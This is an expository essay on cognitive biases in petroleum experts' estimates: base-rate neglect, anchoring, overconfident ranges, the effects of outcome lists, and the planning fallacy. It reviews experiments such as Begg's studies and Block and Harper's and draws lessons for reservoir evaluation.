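*Integrate instead of ignoring* (Milkov, 2017) comes closest to testing whether petroleum explorers neglect base rates. Milkov compared Lundin Petroleum's estimates for 25 exploration wells, drilled off Norway between 2011 and 2015, with past success rates and field sizes in the area. The explorers had put the chance of success too low and the volumes too high. Milkov concludes that explorers ignore base rates, probably because they don't consider them relevant to their own prospects. *Base Rate Neglect* (2017), a conference abstract on the same problem,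 adds that a company's average estimated chance of success can be higher or lower than the recent local success rate.

The Lundin results show that estimates and base rates disagreed, but not why. A company may have good reasons to think its prospects differ from earlier ones. Motivational bias could also explain the overstated volumes. And if the estimators had judged prospects by their likeness to famous fields, they should also have overestimated the chance of success, but they underestimated it.

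No published experiment seems to isolate representativeness in seismic interpretation or reservoir assessment. O'Hagan leaves it out of his 2019 list of biases that matter in elicitation, although he and his colleagues discuss it in their longer 2006 textbook. Wilson, Bond and Shipley also omit it from their 2019 list of biases demonstrated in geoscientists. Resemblance may explain why so many participants in Bond's experiment chose thrusts, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

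The engineer and lawyer design would be easy to adapt. Researchers could give geologists the same description of a prospect, telling a random half that 30% of similar structures in the basin had held oil and the other half that 10% had. The first group's odds of oil should be about 3.9 times as high as the second's, however informative the description is. If the two groups gave nearly the same answers, they would be neglecting the base rate. To test whether resemblance was the reason, the researchers could ask other geologists to rate how closely each prospect resembles a typical producing field, and see whether those ratings predict the stated probabilities better than the base rates do.

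## Giving a single number: anchoring on figures

Once a company has chosen a geological explanation, an expert has to estimate figures for it, such as the porosity of the sandstone or the share of the oil that will be recovered. The expert usually has a number to start from, such as last year's estimate, a value from a neighbouring field, or a figure that the person asking has just mentioned, and any of these can anchor the answer. Anchoring is easier to study with numbers than with geological models, because an experimenter can choose the starting value and assign it at random.

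### The wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants to produce a plainly arbitrary starting value. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

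The anchoring index measures the strength of the pull:

anchoring index = (typical answer after the high anchor − typical answer after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 20/55, or 0.36. The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the answers ended up as far apart as the anchors. The number on the wheel carried no information, so the index should have been 0.

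Indexes from different studies can be hard to compare because they depend on how extreme the anchors are. Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, give the example of asking whether the average temperature in San Francisco is higher or lower than 558 degrees. If this question raised estimates by 20 degrees compared with a question about 58 degrees, the estimates would be badly wrong, but the index would be only 20/500, or 0.04. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, chose their anchors more systematically. They asked a separate group for estimates without an anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for everyone else.

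People can also produce their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. They proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. After four numbers, the running product is 1,680 in descending order and 24 in ascending order. Nobody recorded how far each student got, so the experiment has no anchoring index, but it does suggest that a half-finished calculation can act as an anchor.

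### Why a number affects the answer

Researchers have proposed several explanations for anchoring, and they matter in practice because they point to different remedies.

Tversky and Kahneman thought people adjust away from the anchor and stop too soon. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, describe a more exact version. A person checks whether the anchor is plausible, moves some distance if it isn't, checks again, and stops at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who would accept anything between 25% and 45% for the African countries would therefore stop at 25% when adjusting up from 10% and at 45% when adjusting down from 65%. If this is right, people who are short of time or attention should end up closer to the anchor.

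Another explanation is selective recall. To decide whether the anchor could be right, people look for facts that fit it, and those facts are still on their minds when they give their own estimate. A reservoir engineer who has just considered whether a field could yield more than half its oil will have unusually good fields in mind. If this explanation is right, listing reasons why the anchor might be wrong should reduce its effect.

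The anchor may also distort the response scale, changing how people use numbers but not what they believe. After a question about 1,700 billion barrels, 1,000 billion sounds small, so an engineer who thinks the world's reserves are "moderate" writes down a larger figure. If so, the effect should disappear when she answers in different units, such as years of world consumption.

People may also treat the number as a hint. If an instructor asks whether a field holds more than 200 million barrels, people can reasonably assume that he didn't choose the figure at random. Following such an anchor isn't necessarily a mistake, and the anchor should have less influence when it is less informative.

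*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested several of these predictions in experiments with 1,968 people. Giving people a second mental task made anchoring stronger, as insufficient adjustment predicts. Less informative anchors had less influence, as expected if people use them as hints. The results fitted insufficient adjustment better than selective recall. Röseler and colleagues also say that earlier studies had already falsified the main theory of selective recall.

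However, their own results do not fit well with insufficient adjustment. In four studies with 898 people, they found no sign that time pressure strengthened anchoring. Anchoring itself was weak or absent in two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two options, so those two provide little evidence about what strengthens it.

The study of river lengths was also a weaker test than it looks. Röseler and colleagues gave 180 people a list of 30 rivers, with a hint for each that was about half or double the true length. Some participants had two minutes for the list and the others had no time limit. The timed group finished in less than half the time, but most of them completed only 12 to 17 rivers, while almost everybody in the other group completed all 30. Both groups therefore spent roughly nine seconds on each river, and the timed group did not report feeling more hurried.

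The remaining study is better evidence because it limited the time for each question. It found the usual anchoring effect, but time pressure did not strengthen it. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the insufficient-adjustment theory, though they still consider some form of adjustment the most promising explanation.

Several processes probably contribute to anchoring, in proportions that vary with the task. If people treat an anchor as a hint about the answer, that would help explain why informative anchors have a stronger effect than uninformative ones. But hints can't easily explain the wheel-of-fortune result, because participants watched the wheel spin.

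### When the anchor is in the question

Experts often have to give the probability that a quantity exceeds some threshold, and the threshold can act as an anchor. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan describes testing this on people attending his courses. He told them that 52.0 million people in England and Wales had stated their religion, or lack of one, in the 2011 census, and that 33.2 million of them were Christian. He then asked for the probability that more than 8 million of the remaining 18.8 million were Muslim, and the probability that more than 2 million were.

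O'Hagan randomly varied which question came first, and participants could not see the second question until they had answered the first. About 90 people received each version. On average, those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities in answer to both questions than those who started with 2 million.

The participants were not a random sample of any population, but the pattern was consistent. O'Hagan ran the exercise in ten courses over four years, with groups that included British, Italian and Nordic participants. Both probabilities shifted in the predicted direction in nine of the courses, and only one did in the tenth. If the order had made no difference, a result this consistent would occur no more than about one time in 90.

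People who saw the high anchor of 8 million first were closer to the truth on one question and further from it on the other. Duffy (2013) reported in *Muslims, benefits and teenage pregnancies* that Muslims made up about 5% of the population, which would be a little under 3 million people in England and Wales. The true number was therefore between 2 million and 8 million.

They may also have taken 8 million as a hint. The figure would not have seemed absurd to many of them, since Duffy reports that the British public's average guess for the Muslim share was 24%. O'Hagan chose the order at random, but participants had no reason to know that. A company that asks a geologist for the chance that a field exceeds 100 million barrels should therefore expect the question to influence her next answer, about the chance that it exceeds 20 million.

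#### Anchoring on one step of several

A probability can also be an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag, returning each marble before the next draw. Most preferred to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, rather than one red marble from a bag that was 50% red, although the run of seven has only a 48% chance. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, although that bet has a 52% chance of winning.

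Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the probability of a single draw and adjust too little. People who start from 90% therefore overestimate the chance of seven successes in a row, and people who start from 10% underestimate the chance of at least one success in seven draws. The same error would make plans look too safe, because a plan usually needs many steps to go right, and complicated equipment look too reliable, because one failed part can stop it.

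Suppose a prospect contains oil only if four independent geological conditions hold, and each has an 80% chance. The chance of oil is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. A geologist who starts from 80% and lowers it to account for the other three conditions could easily say 60%. She can avoid this error by writing down the four probabilities and multiplying them, although each may still be wrong.

Anchoring might also explain why the physicians studied by Arkes and colleagues overestimated the probability of two-step outcomes. But the lung specialists in that study gave their overall figure first, so they would have had to anchor on a component that nobody had yet asked them about.

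### Oil reserves, house prices and prison sentences

Begg has used the standard anchoring procedure with oil, gas and mining professionals, many of whom deal with uncertainty in their work. He asked one group whether the world's proved oil reserves in 2003 were greater or less than 574 billion barrels, and another group whether they were greater or less than 1,722 billion. The best estimates that followed averaged 682 billion in the first group and 1,932 billion in the second, so the anchoring index is 1,250/1,148, or about 1.1.

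An index above 1 is surprising, because if people adjust from the anchors towards a shared idea of the truth, the group averages should be closer together than the anchors. Each group's average was higher than its anchor, by 108 billion barrels in one group and 210 billion in the other. The anchors are 50% below and 50% above 1,148 billion, which is presumably the figure Begg took as correct. If so, the group with the high anchor adjusted away from the correct figure.

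The choice of scale explains part of this. People may think about very large quantities in ratios. The high anchor was 3 times the low one, and the average answer from the high-anchor group was 2.8 times that from the low-anchor group, so the index on a ratio scale is about 0.95. Begg also used averages, which a few enormous guesses can raise, whereas Tversky and Kahneman used medians.

Even so, the two groups' answers depended almost entirely on the number in the question. The professionals probably had little idea of the total and assumed that an experienced petroleum instructor would mention a sensible figure, so their reliance on it was more reasonable than it first appears. The result is also weak evidence of how they estimate the size of a particular field, for which they would have data.

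Experiments with estate agents have used tasks closer to their normal work. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked agents and people outside the business to value houses after seeing an asking price that the researchers had varied. Welsh, Delfabbro and colleagues (2011), in *Individual differences in anchoring*, note that the asking price influenced everybody's valuations. Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), puts the anchoring index at 41% for the agents and 48% for business students with no experience of the property market.

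A buyer can reasonably give some weight to an asking price because it normally reflects something about the house, but a dice roll has no bearing on a crime. Birte Englich and two colleagues had German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and roll a pair of dice loaded to show either 3 or 9. The participants said whether the sentence should be longer or shorter than that number of months, then chose a sentence. Kahneman reports average sentences of five months after a 3 and eight months after a 9.

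| Participants | Quantity | Low anchor → answer | High anchor → answer | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's participants | African countries in the UN | 10% → 25% | 65% → 45% | 0.36 |
| German legal professionals | Sentence for shoplifting | 3 → 5 months | 9 → 8 months | 0.50 |
| Oil, gas and mining professionals | World oil reserves, billion barrels | 574 → 682 | 1,722 → 1,932 | 1.09 |

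The reserves question came with a believable anchor, while the wheel and the dice gave random ones, so these figures don't show that petroleum staff are three times as biased as Tversky and Kahneman's participants. The dice result is the most troubling, because the legal professionals rolled the dice themselves and were making the kind of decision that lawyers train for.

### How large the effect is on average

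The experiments described above are well known partly because their results were striking, so a meta-analysis gives a fairer idea of the typical effect. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). With a difference that large, the average person in the high-anchor group gives a higher answer than about 80% of the low-anchor group.

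Publication bias raises such averages, because studies that find no effect are less likely to appear in journals. Schley and Weingarten found extensive signs of it, but the average was still large after they corrected for it. An earlier version of their paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, described the reduction as small. So publication bias cannot plausibly account for the whole effect.

Anchoring may matter more in some areas than in others. *Anchoring in economics* combined 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept to give it up. The average effect was moderate, and smaller than early studies had suggested.

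*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, is a separate meta-analysis of anchoring in legal decisions. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one, according to Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences possibly making court rulings biased*. The gap probably arises because studies without a control group compare a high anchor with a low one, and the two pull judgements in opposite directions. Bystranowski and colleagues also found some evidence of publication bias.

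The average of 0.825 is a poor guide to any single case because the results varied widely. Schley and Weingarten attribute about 94% of the variation to real differences between studies and the rest to chance. The effect was smaller, or absent, when the anchor was a random number or measured something other than the quantity in question. The metastudy also found that less informative anchors had less influence. Begg tells his trainees that random anchors can have effects just as large as credible ones, which may be true of particular experiments but isn't the usual pattern.

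The evidence on whether paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring is mixed. Tversky and Kahneman found that it did not, while Schley and Weingarten found smaller anchoring effects in studies that offered incentives, though those studies may have differed in other ways too. The metastudy varied incentives experimentally and found that they made little or no difference, so a company should not expect bonuses for accuracy to prevent anchoring.

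#### Numbers seen in passing

In the standard procedure, people have to compare the anchor with a quantity before they estimate that quantity. Some psychologists have claimed that a number can influence estimates without any comparison, simply because it is in view. If so, the licence number on the cover of a report could affect a geologist's estimate of the reserves it describes.

The evidence for incidental anchoring is weak. Schley and Weingarten list incidental anchors among those with reduced or no effects. Röseler and colleagues describe an experiment in which price estimates were influenced by numbers shown too briefly to notice, but only under time pressure. A later study failed to reproduce the effect. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, recommends checking such findings with replications that are published whatever their outcome and meta-analyses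 that correct for publication bias. Ordinary anchoring has held up well in these meta-analyses, but incidental anchoring has not. A geologist can probably ignore the licence number, but she should be wary of a figure in the question.

### Does expertise help?

The estate agents and legal professionals show that expertise doesn't make people immune to anchoring. It is harder to say whether expertise reduces the effect, because working in a field is only a rough sign of knowing the quantity being estimated. Welsh and colleagues criticise Northcraft and Neale for dividing people only by whether they worked in real estate. Unreasonable asking prices influenced the outsiders less than reasonable ones did, but Northcraft and Neale did not examine whether the same was true of the agents. Experienced agents might recognise an unreasonable price more easily than outsiders would.

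Welsh and colleagues avoided the problem of defining experts by letting people become more skilled during the experiment. They had 102 people play 140 hands of simplified poker against a computer. In each hand, players said whether their chance of winning was above or below a random number between 5% and 95%, then estimated that chance and placed a bet. They saw the result straight away.

The players' estimates followed the true chances closely, with an average correlation of 0.86 after controlling for the anchors. Their correlation with the anchors, after controlling for the true chances, averaged 0.24. This second correlation fell by 0.10 between the first and last quarters of the game (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.14). Players with more poker experience were no less anchored overall, but they were more likely to improve during the game.

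Welsh and colleagues concluded that anchoring falls as expertise grows, but the players may instead have learned to ignore the random numbers after seeing 140 of them in a row. A petroleum engineer can't learn this at work, because the figures she sees are usually relevant. She also waits months or years for a result, while the players waited seconds.

Other evidence on whether knowledge reduces anchoring is mixed. In the metastudy, people who said they knew more about a subject were less influenced by anchors. But *What have I just done?* found that anchors influenced people's estimates of their own recent behaviour as much as their estimates of other people's. Bystranowski and colleagues found only preliminary evidence that legal expertise changes the size of the effect.

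Someone who knows the answer doesn't need an anchor, so at some point knowledge must help people resist one. An expert who has measured a field's porosity in ten wells should be hard to mislead about it. But she may be as easy to influence as anyone else when she estimates how much oil an undrilled structure will produce, which is when companies most need her judgement.

### Analogues and base cases

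Anchors are common in reservoir work. Welsh and colleagues point out that oil and gas companies regularly start from analogue data when they discuss a prospect's chance of success, likely size and value, and development cost.

Even moderate anchoring could be expensive. In the earlier example of a trap with a sealing fault, the oil in place was about 150 million barrels. Suppose two engineers estimate the recoverable share, one starting from a field that yielded 20% of its oil and the other from a field that yielded 40%. If their anchoring index is 0.36, as with the wheel, their estimates will differ by about 7 percentage points, or 11 million barrels. At $8 a barrel and a 24% chance of success, the expected values will differ by about $21 million, roughly a third of the cost of the well.

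But an analogue, unlike a spin of a wheel, can be relevant to the estimate. If similar fields tend to have similar recovery, the two engineers should give different answers, because they have different information. An index of 0.36 might even be too low. The engineers make a mistake only if they follow the analogue more closely than its resemblance to the prospect justifies, and we can't tell whether they do from the index alone.

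A fair test would give every engineer both analogues and vary only the order, as in the well-data test proposed earlier for interpreters. O'Hagan's census exercise used almost the same design. The researchers should tell the engineers that the order is random, so that nobody takes it as a hint about which analogue is better.

Last year's estimate is another common anchor. Suppose a company estimated a field at 80 million barrels, and a review of new data by someone who hadn't seen that figure would put it at 40 million. An engineer who knows the old figure and has an anchoring index of 0.36 would estimate 0.36 × 80 + 0.64 × 40, or about 54 million. If she repeats the exercise each year with no further data, her next two estimates will be about 45 and 42 million. The error shrinks quickly, but the company may approve a platform based on the 54 million. An outsider would also see three downward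 revisions in a row and might conclude that the field kept getting worse, even though all the new data arrived in the first year.

Such a run of revisions doesn't prove anchoring. The engineer may believe the old estimate contained information the new data do not replace, or a manager may dislike announcing large cuts.

Begg points to the habit of beginning a project evaluation with a base case, a single set of assumptions about volumes, costs and the like, and building other scenarios around it. If the base case starts from a poorly chosen analogue, the same error can carry over into every scenario. The base case can also anchor the low and high estimates, which may be one reason experts' ranges are too narrow.

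## Giving a range and spreading probability over outcomes

Companies also ask their experts for a range, because a single estimate doesn't show how far wrong it might be. Those ranges are usually too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman summarised several studies in which people gave their 1st and 99th percentiles for quantities they didn't know. The true value should have fallen outside those limits 2% of the time, but in most of the studies it did about 30% of the time. Both sophisticated and naive participants made this error, and rewards for good calibration did not eliminate it.

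One of these studies, *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1982), asked people for ranges on quantities such as total US egg production in 1965. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) reports that only about 33% of the 50% ranges contained the true value. If people's errors follow a bell curve, those ranges needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to contain it half the time, and the 98% ranges that missed 30% of the time needed to be about 2.2 times as wide. So people seem to do worst at the extremes, where a company looks for the outcomes that could ruin it.

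### Does a best guess narrow the range?

Tversky and Kahneman thought that anchoring was at least partly why people give ranges that are too narrow. On their account, a person asked for a 90th percentile starts from her best estimate and moves up, but not far enough. She also doesn't move down far enough for the 10th percentile, so her 80% range is too narrow.

They tested this by asking for the same judgement in two ways. One group gave either a 10th or a 90th percentile for each of 24 quantities, such as the distance by air from New Delhi to Peking. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave the odds that the true value lay on one side of each. People answering the second question are more likely to start from the value they are shown, or from even odds, than from their own best guess. Without bias, the second group should have given odds of 9 to 1, but their median answer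 was 3 to 1.

The first group was overconfident. Events to which they had given a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. Block and Harper calculate that the group's 80% ranges would therefore have contained the true value in only 52% of cases. The second group gave such events an average probability of 34%, but 26% of them happened, so Tversky and Kahneman called this group too conservative.

But the median odds in the second group were 3 to 1 against, which imply a 25% chance, almost exactly how often the events happened. The median is a fairer measure than the average here, because the average would exceed 10% even if nobody were biased. A few people whose best guesses lie beyond the limit will reasonably expect the true value to lie there too, and their answers pull the average up.

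This experiment shows that the form of the question matters a great deal. It doesn't show that people in the first group started from a best guess, because nobody recorded what they were thinking. Block and Harper looked for more direct evidence. They reasoned that if people already start from a silent best guess, making them write it down should either change nothing or narrow their ranges slightly by making the anchor more prominent.

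Their participants, mostly psychology students, estimated unfamiliar quantities such as the area of Singapore. Some gave only a range. Others first wrote down their own best guess or saw another participant's. The table shows how often the ranges contained the true value across five experiments.

| Before giving the range | 50% ranges | 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| No best guess | 35% | 34–35% |
| Kept own best guess in mind | not tested | 35% |
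| Wrote down own best guess | 42–47% | 40–45% |
| Saw someone else's best guess | 27–33% | 31–35% |

Writing down a best guess improved the hit rate by about ten percentage points in most comparisons, the opposite of what Tversky and Kahneman's account suggests. In the experiments with 90% ranges, the ranges also became significantly wider. In those with 50% ranges, the change in width was not statistically significant, and the improvement apparently came from slightly wider ranges and slightly better guesses together.

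Block and Harper suggest that people realise how little they know when they have to write down an estimate. In one experiment, participants rated their ability to estimate each quantity on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 3.5 among those who had written down a guess, 4.3 among those who had given no guess and 5.1 among those who had seen somebody else's. Seeing another person's guess apparently made participants feel better informed, although that person knew no more than they did.

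The results don't rule out anchoring. People who kept a best guess in mind did no better than those who received no such instruction, as we'd expect if everyone starts from a silent guess anyway. That guess may well narrow the range, and writing it down may partly reverse the narrowing. The middle of the range also shifted towards other people's guesses, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. But Block and Harper did refute the simpler claim that asking for a best guess must make overconfidence worse.

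#### Oil and gas staff

In the petroleum industry, asking for a best guess before a range may increase overconfidence. Heywood-Smith, Welsh and Begg (2008), in *Cognitive Errors in Estimation*, gave 56 oil and gas staff technical scenarios similar to those they might meet at work, and took the correct answers from published field data. Participants who gave a best guess before their 80% range were more overconfident than those who didn't. Anchors supplied by the researchers could do as much harm by moving the whole range up or down. Participants who knew more about the particular quantities were no less susceptible.

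Two of the same researchers later tested whether expertise explains the conflict. Bruza, Welsh and colleagues proposed in *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?* (2011) that people who know little about a subject think in round numbers. Someone who thinks in hundreds might give a range of 100 to 200. If she first has to give a best guess and says 100, she needs a number on either side of it, so she says 0 to 200. An expert who thinks in smaller steps has no such reason to widen her range, so the anchor should have more effect on her.

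The participants were 307 psychology students, who were asked for 80% ranges on Australian football and general knowledge. The table gives the average width of the ranges as a fraction of the true value.

| Questions | Knowledge | Range only | Best guess first | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Low | 0.110 | 0.176 | 60% |
| Football | High | 0.041 | 0.074 | 80% |
| General | Low | 0.157 | 0.265 | 69% |
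| General | High | 0.109 | 0.150 | 38% |

A best guess widened the ranges in all four comparisons. Bruza and colleagues concluded that it had more effect on people who knew less. Their ranges did widen more in absolute terms, but the football enthusiasts' ranges widened by a larger percentage. The researchers found no difference between the groups' responses with a standard statistical test, but found a clear difference with a test they had designed for the purpose. The "experts" were only students who thought they knew at least as much about football as the average Australian. The round-number theory therefore remains plausible but has little support.

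Bruza and colleagues list five earlier studies in which a best guess widened ranges and two that support the anchoring explanation. One of the two is the study of oil and gas staff, which deserves more weight in the petroleum industry than its size suggests because it used realistic tasks. But its 56 participants, divided between conditions, are too few to settle the question. A company could run the same test on its own engineers, using old fields with known results and asking a random half for a best guess first. Until then, it can avoid the problem by asking for the plausible range first.

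### What people mean by 95%

Anchoring is only one possible reason for narrow ranges. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan suggests that people find small probabilities hard to judge, so when asked for a 95% range they give one they consider "very likely" to contain the answer, and would give the same range if asked for 99%.

He tested this by asking people on one of his courses to imagine they were taxi drivers taking a customer to Heathrow Airport on a Friday evening. Google Maps gave a journey time of 33 minutes in usual traffic. Participants gave a time they were 95% confident the journey would not exceed, and a "plausible" limit they were almost sure it would not exceed. As in his census exercise, O'Hagan randomly varied the order of the two questions.

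The first answer averaged about 90 minutes, whether people were asked first for the 95% limit or the plausible limit. Those who started with the 95% limit then gave a higher figure for the plausible limit, and those who started with the plausible limit gave a lower figure for the 95% limit. Evidently, people distinguished between the two limits only when they had a first answer to compare the second with. O'Hagan notes that this was a single small group.

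Block and Harper found a similar pattern on a larger scale. People who gave 90% ranges were right about 35% of the time, and so were people who gave 50% ranges. When people gave no best guess for an unfamiliar quantity, the upper end of their 50% range was typically three to four times the lower end. If beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, someone whose 50% range runs from 50 to 200 should give a 90% range from about 18 to 540, with an upper end nearly 30 times the lower one. The upper end of the actual 90% ranges was only about four times the lower end. The experiments used different people and somewhat different questions, but those differences can't plausibly explain so large a shortfall.

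Measured overconfidence depends partly on the percentage the tester asks for. If a person gives much the same range whatever the percentage, and her ranges contain the true value half the time, she will look calibrated in a test of 50% ranges and badly overconfident in a test of 95% ranges. Anyone who asks an expert for an 80% range should therefore check what she means by it, for example by asking whether she would be surprised if two in ten of her ranges missed the true value.

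#### Questions, pressure and usefulness

Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the test questions. O'Hagan suggests that when researchers choose questions with known answers, they may unconsciously favour interesting ones, which often have surprising answers. A sensible person will miss many of these. Drawing questions at random from a complete list, such as every field in a basin, would remove this problem.

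Experts may also narrow their ranges to look like experts. Begg describes managers who respond to a range with "what are we paying you for?" and ask for a single number. Companies also tend to choose projects whose advocates sound most confident. But O'Hagan points out that fear of being wrong can make experts give ranges that are too wide.

Even without such pressure, people may prefer a narrow range because it gives the listener more information. Bruza and colleagues cite Yaniv and Foster's theory that people trade accuracy against informativeness. An engineer who says that a field holds between one million and ten billion barrels will almost certainly be right, but her range is too wide to use for planning a platform. If she gives a range to be helpful, she'll make it narrower than her knowledge justifies. This habit is sensible in conversation but harmful in a risk calculation, because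 the software calculates as if an 80% range had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

Finally, O'Hagan suggests that experts develop rules of thumb for the questions they answer every day and rely on them too much when answering less routine ones. These explanations could all be partly true, and few of the experiments distinguish between them.

### Tests on petroleum professionals

Exploration geologists routinely give 80% ranges for quantities such as porosity and reservoir thickness before a company drills (Hawkins, Coopersmith and Cunningham, 2002, cited in Bruza and colleagues). The industry has had reason to doubt such ranges since at least 1976, when Capen wrote about the difficulty of assessing uncertainty. JPT's *Industry Needs Re-Education in Uncertainty Assessment* cites Capen's article and argues that the industry still doesn't know how to assess uncertainty reliably.

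Begg asks participants in his training courses for their 10th and 90th percentiles on ten questions, such as the height of Chicago's tallest building. Among 1,123 participants from oil, gas and mining, only 30% to 40% of the ranges contained the true value, when 80% should have. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the truth, the ranges would have to be about 2.4 to 3.3 times as wide to reach 80%. Some of the ranges must have missed because they were centred too high or too low, and widening is a poor way to correct those.

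A quiz on facts that reservoir engineers don't need for their work, such as the height of a building in Chicago, could make a competent engineer look worse at giving ranges than she is at work. Block and Harper found that people were roughly calibrated when they gave 50% ranges for familiar things, such as the height of a soft-drink can. Begg's courses mixed general-knowledge questions with questions about the participants' own companies, and he reports the results together. An earlier set of 3,435 people, tested before 1998, answered only general-knowledge questions.

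To answer this objection, Welsh, Bratvold and Begg (2005), in *Cognitive biases in the petroleum industry*, extended Capen's study of overconfidence among SPE members, using only questions about oil and gas. Staff from a variety of companies still showed a range of biases, and industry experience did not reduce them. The use of general-knowledge questions therefore can't fully explain the biases. But someone answering a questionnaire has no well logs or colleagues to consult and no time to check, so these tests still measure quick judgement. They do show that people can give narrow ranges without a strong motive, since no drilling budget depends on their answers. The ranges that companies used to approve projects are a better test of their forecasts.

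Ranges that are too narrow can be expensive even when their averages are right. In an example from Begg, experts' 80% ranges gave a development project an expected net present value (its future cash flows in today's money) of $246 million. If those ranges had only a 50% chance of containing the truth, which Begg considers typical, the project's true expected value was a loss of $10 million. He kept each input's average the same and changed only its spread.

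For example, suppose a company builds a platform that can produce 50 million barrels. If the field is equally likely to hold 40 or 60 million recoverable barrels, the company will sell 40 or 50 million, an average of 45 million. If the field is equally likely to hold 20 or 80 million, the company will sell 20 or 50 million, an average of 35 million. The field's average size is 50 million barrels in both cases, but the wider range lowers average sales because the platform can't produce more than 50 million.

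### How the list of outcomes shifts the probabilities

A company can list the possible outcomes and ask the expert to divide 100% among them, instead of asking for percentiles. The answers then depend on who wrote the list.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, found that people were quite insensitive to what had been left out of a list of reasons why a car might fail to start. One group received seven categories of problem. Another received only the first three, with everything else under "all other problems". The second group gave those three categories higher probabilities than the first group did, although the probabilities should have been the same and "all other problems" should have absorbed the probability of the four omitted categories. Splitting one category into two also made it seem more important, but adding detail to the whole list had little effect.

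Availability is one explanation, because people who don't see "ignition problems" on the list may not think of them. Another is that the categories are ambiguous, so people disagree about whether a particular fault belongs under a listed heading or under "all other". People might also trust the list and assume that anything missing from it is rare. Russo and Kolzow tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). They varied how credible the story behind the list was, asked people to think of causes, and separately asked them to sort causes into categories. They found that availability was a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguity could add to the problem.

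A list of categories can distort judgement even when it is complete. O'Hagan describes a tendency, known as the range-frequency compromise, to spread probability fairly evenly over the categories offered. He gave people on a course a table of China's past results and asked how many medals it would win at the next summer Olympics. One group's lowest category was "less than 60", which the other group saw split into "between 50 and 59" and "less than 50". The average probability of fewer than 60 medals was 0.077 in the first group and 0.104 in the second, though both groups knew that the total could be below 60.

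A simple model shows how strong such a pull would have to be:

stated probability = (1 − w) × real belief + w ÷ number of categories

Here w is the weight a person gives to an even spread. The first version had eight categories. The second had nine, and two of those covered totals below 60. The two averages fit a real belief of about 6% and a w of about 0.28, so the participants would have moved more than a quarter of the way towards treating every category alike. With two unknowns and two figures, the model was bound to fit, so this illustrates the model but doesn't test it. O'Hagan's sample was also small, and he says it doesn't prove the effect.

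Spreading probability evenly over a list of outcomes lowers the probability of the most likely outcome and raises that of the unlikely ones. This makes people look too cautious, whereas asking them for percentiles makes them look too sure. An engineer might give 40 to 60 million barrels as her 80% range for a field, then put only 55% on the same range when it is one of five size categories. Her answers contradict each other and neither is obviously right, but a company that asked only one of the questions would not notice the contradiction.

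#### Drilling time

A similar effect occurs when people estimate how long a job will take. *The planning fallacy in oil and gas decision-making* (Welsh, Rees and colleagues, 2010) reports a drilling experiment by Begg and three colleagues. The participants were three groups of petroleum engineering students and a group of industry engineers with an average of ten years' experience. They read about a real well and estimated the hours needed for drilling, "tripping" (pulling the drill pipe out of the hole and putting it back), rigging and all associated problems.

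About half the participants saw the problems as a single item. The others saw a list of six: conditioning the drilling mud, controlling the pressure in the well, "fishing" for equipment lost down the hole, severe weather, rig repairs and logistics delays. The list changed estimates of problem time by more than 100 hours on average. According to Begg, every group's estimate became more accurate, and the experienced engineers improved the most. Fourth-year students, who'd had some training in decision-making, came closest to the true figure.

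The engineers must have known about all six kinds of trouble, but experience alone evidently did not bring these to mind, and the phrase "all associated problems" did not lead the engineers to add up the hours. Begg similarly attributes the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long complex tasks will take, to people imagining a single scenario in which most things go to plan.

But the experiment used only one well, and its problems evidently took longer than people expected. On a well that went smoothly, the six-item list might have made estimates worse. People may also write down a few hours for every item, even rare ones, so a list of 20 problems could produce far too high a total. To find the right level of detail, a company would need to compare both kinds of estimate with its records for many wells. Begg advises breaking up coarse categories but keeping the list manageable,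 and not putting a category with a 1% chance beside one with a 30% chance.

### Chains of conditions

An expert who has listed the possible problems still has to combine their probabilities. Suppose each of the six drilling problems has a 10% chance of occurring, independently of the others. The chance of avoiding all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so the chance of at least one is 47%. Someone who sees 10% six times may anchor on it, as people did with the marble bets, and conclude that trouble is unlikely.

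People in those bets also made the opposite error when every event in a series had to go right. If a project has seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the whole project has only a 48% chance (0.9⁷). A manager who reviews the steps one at a time could approve every one and still have a plan that will probably fail.

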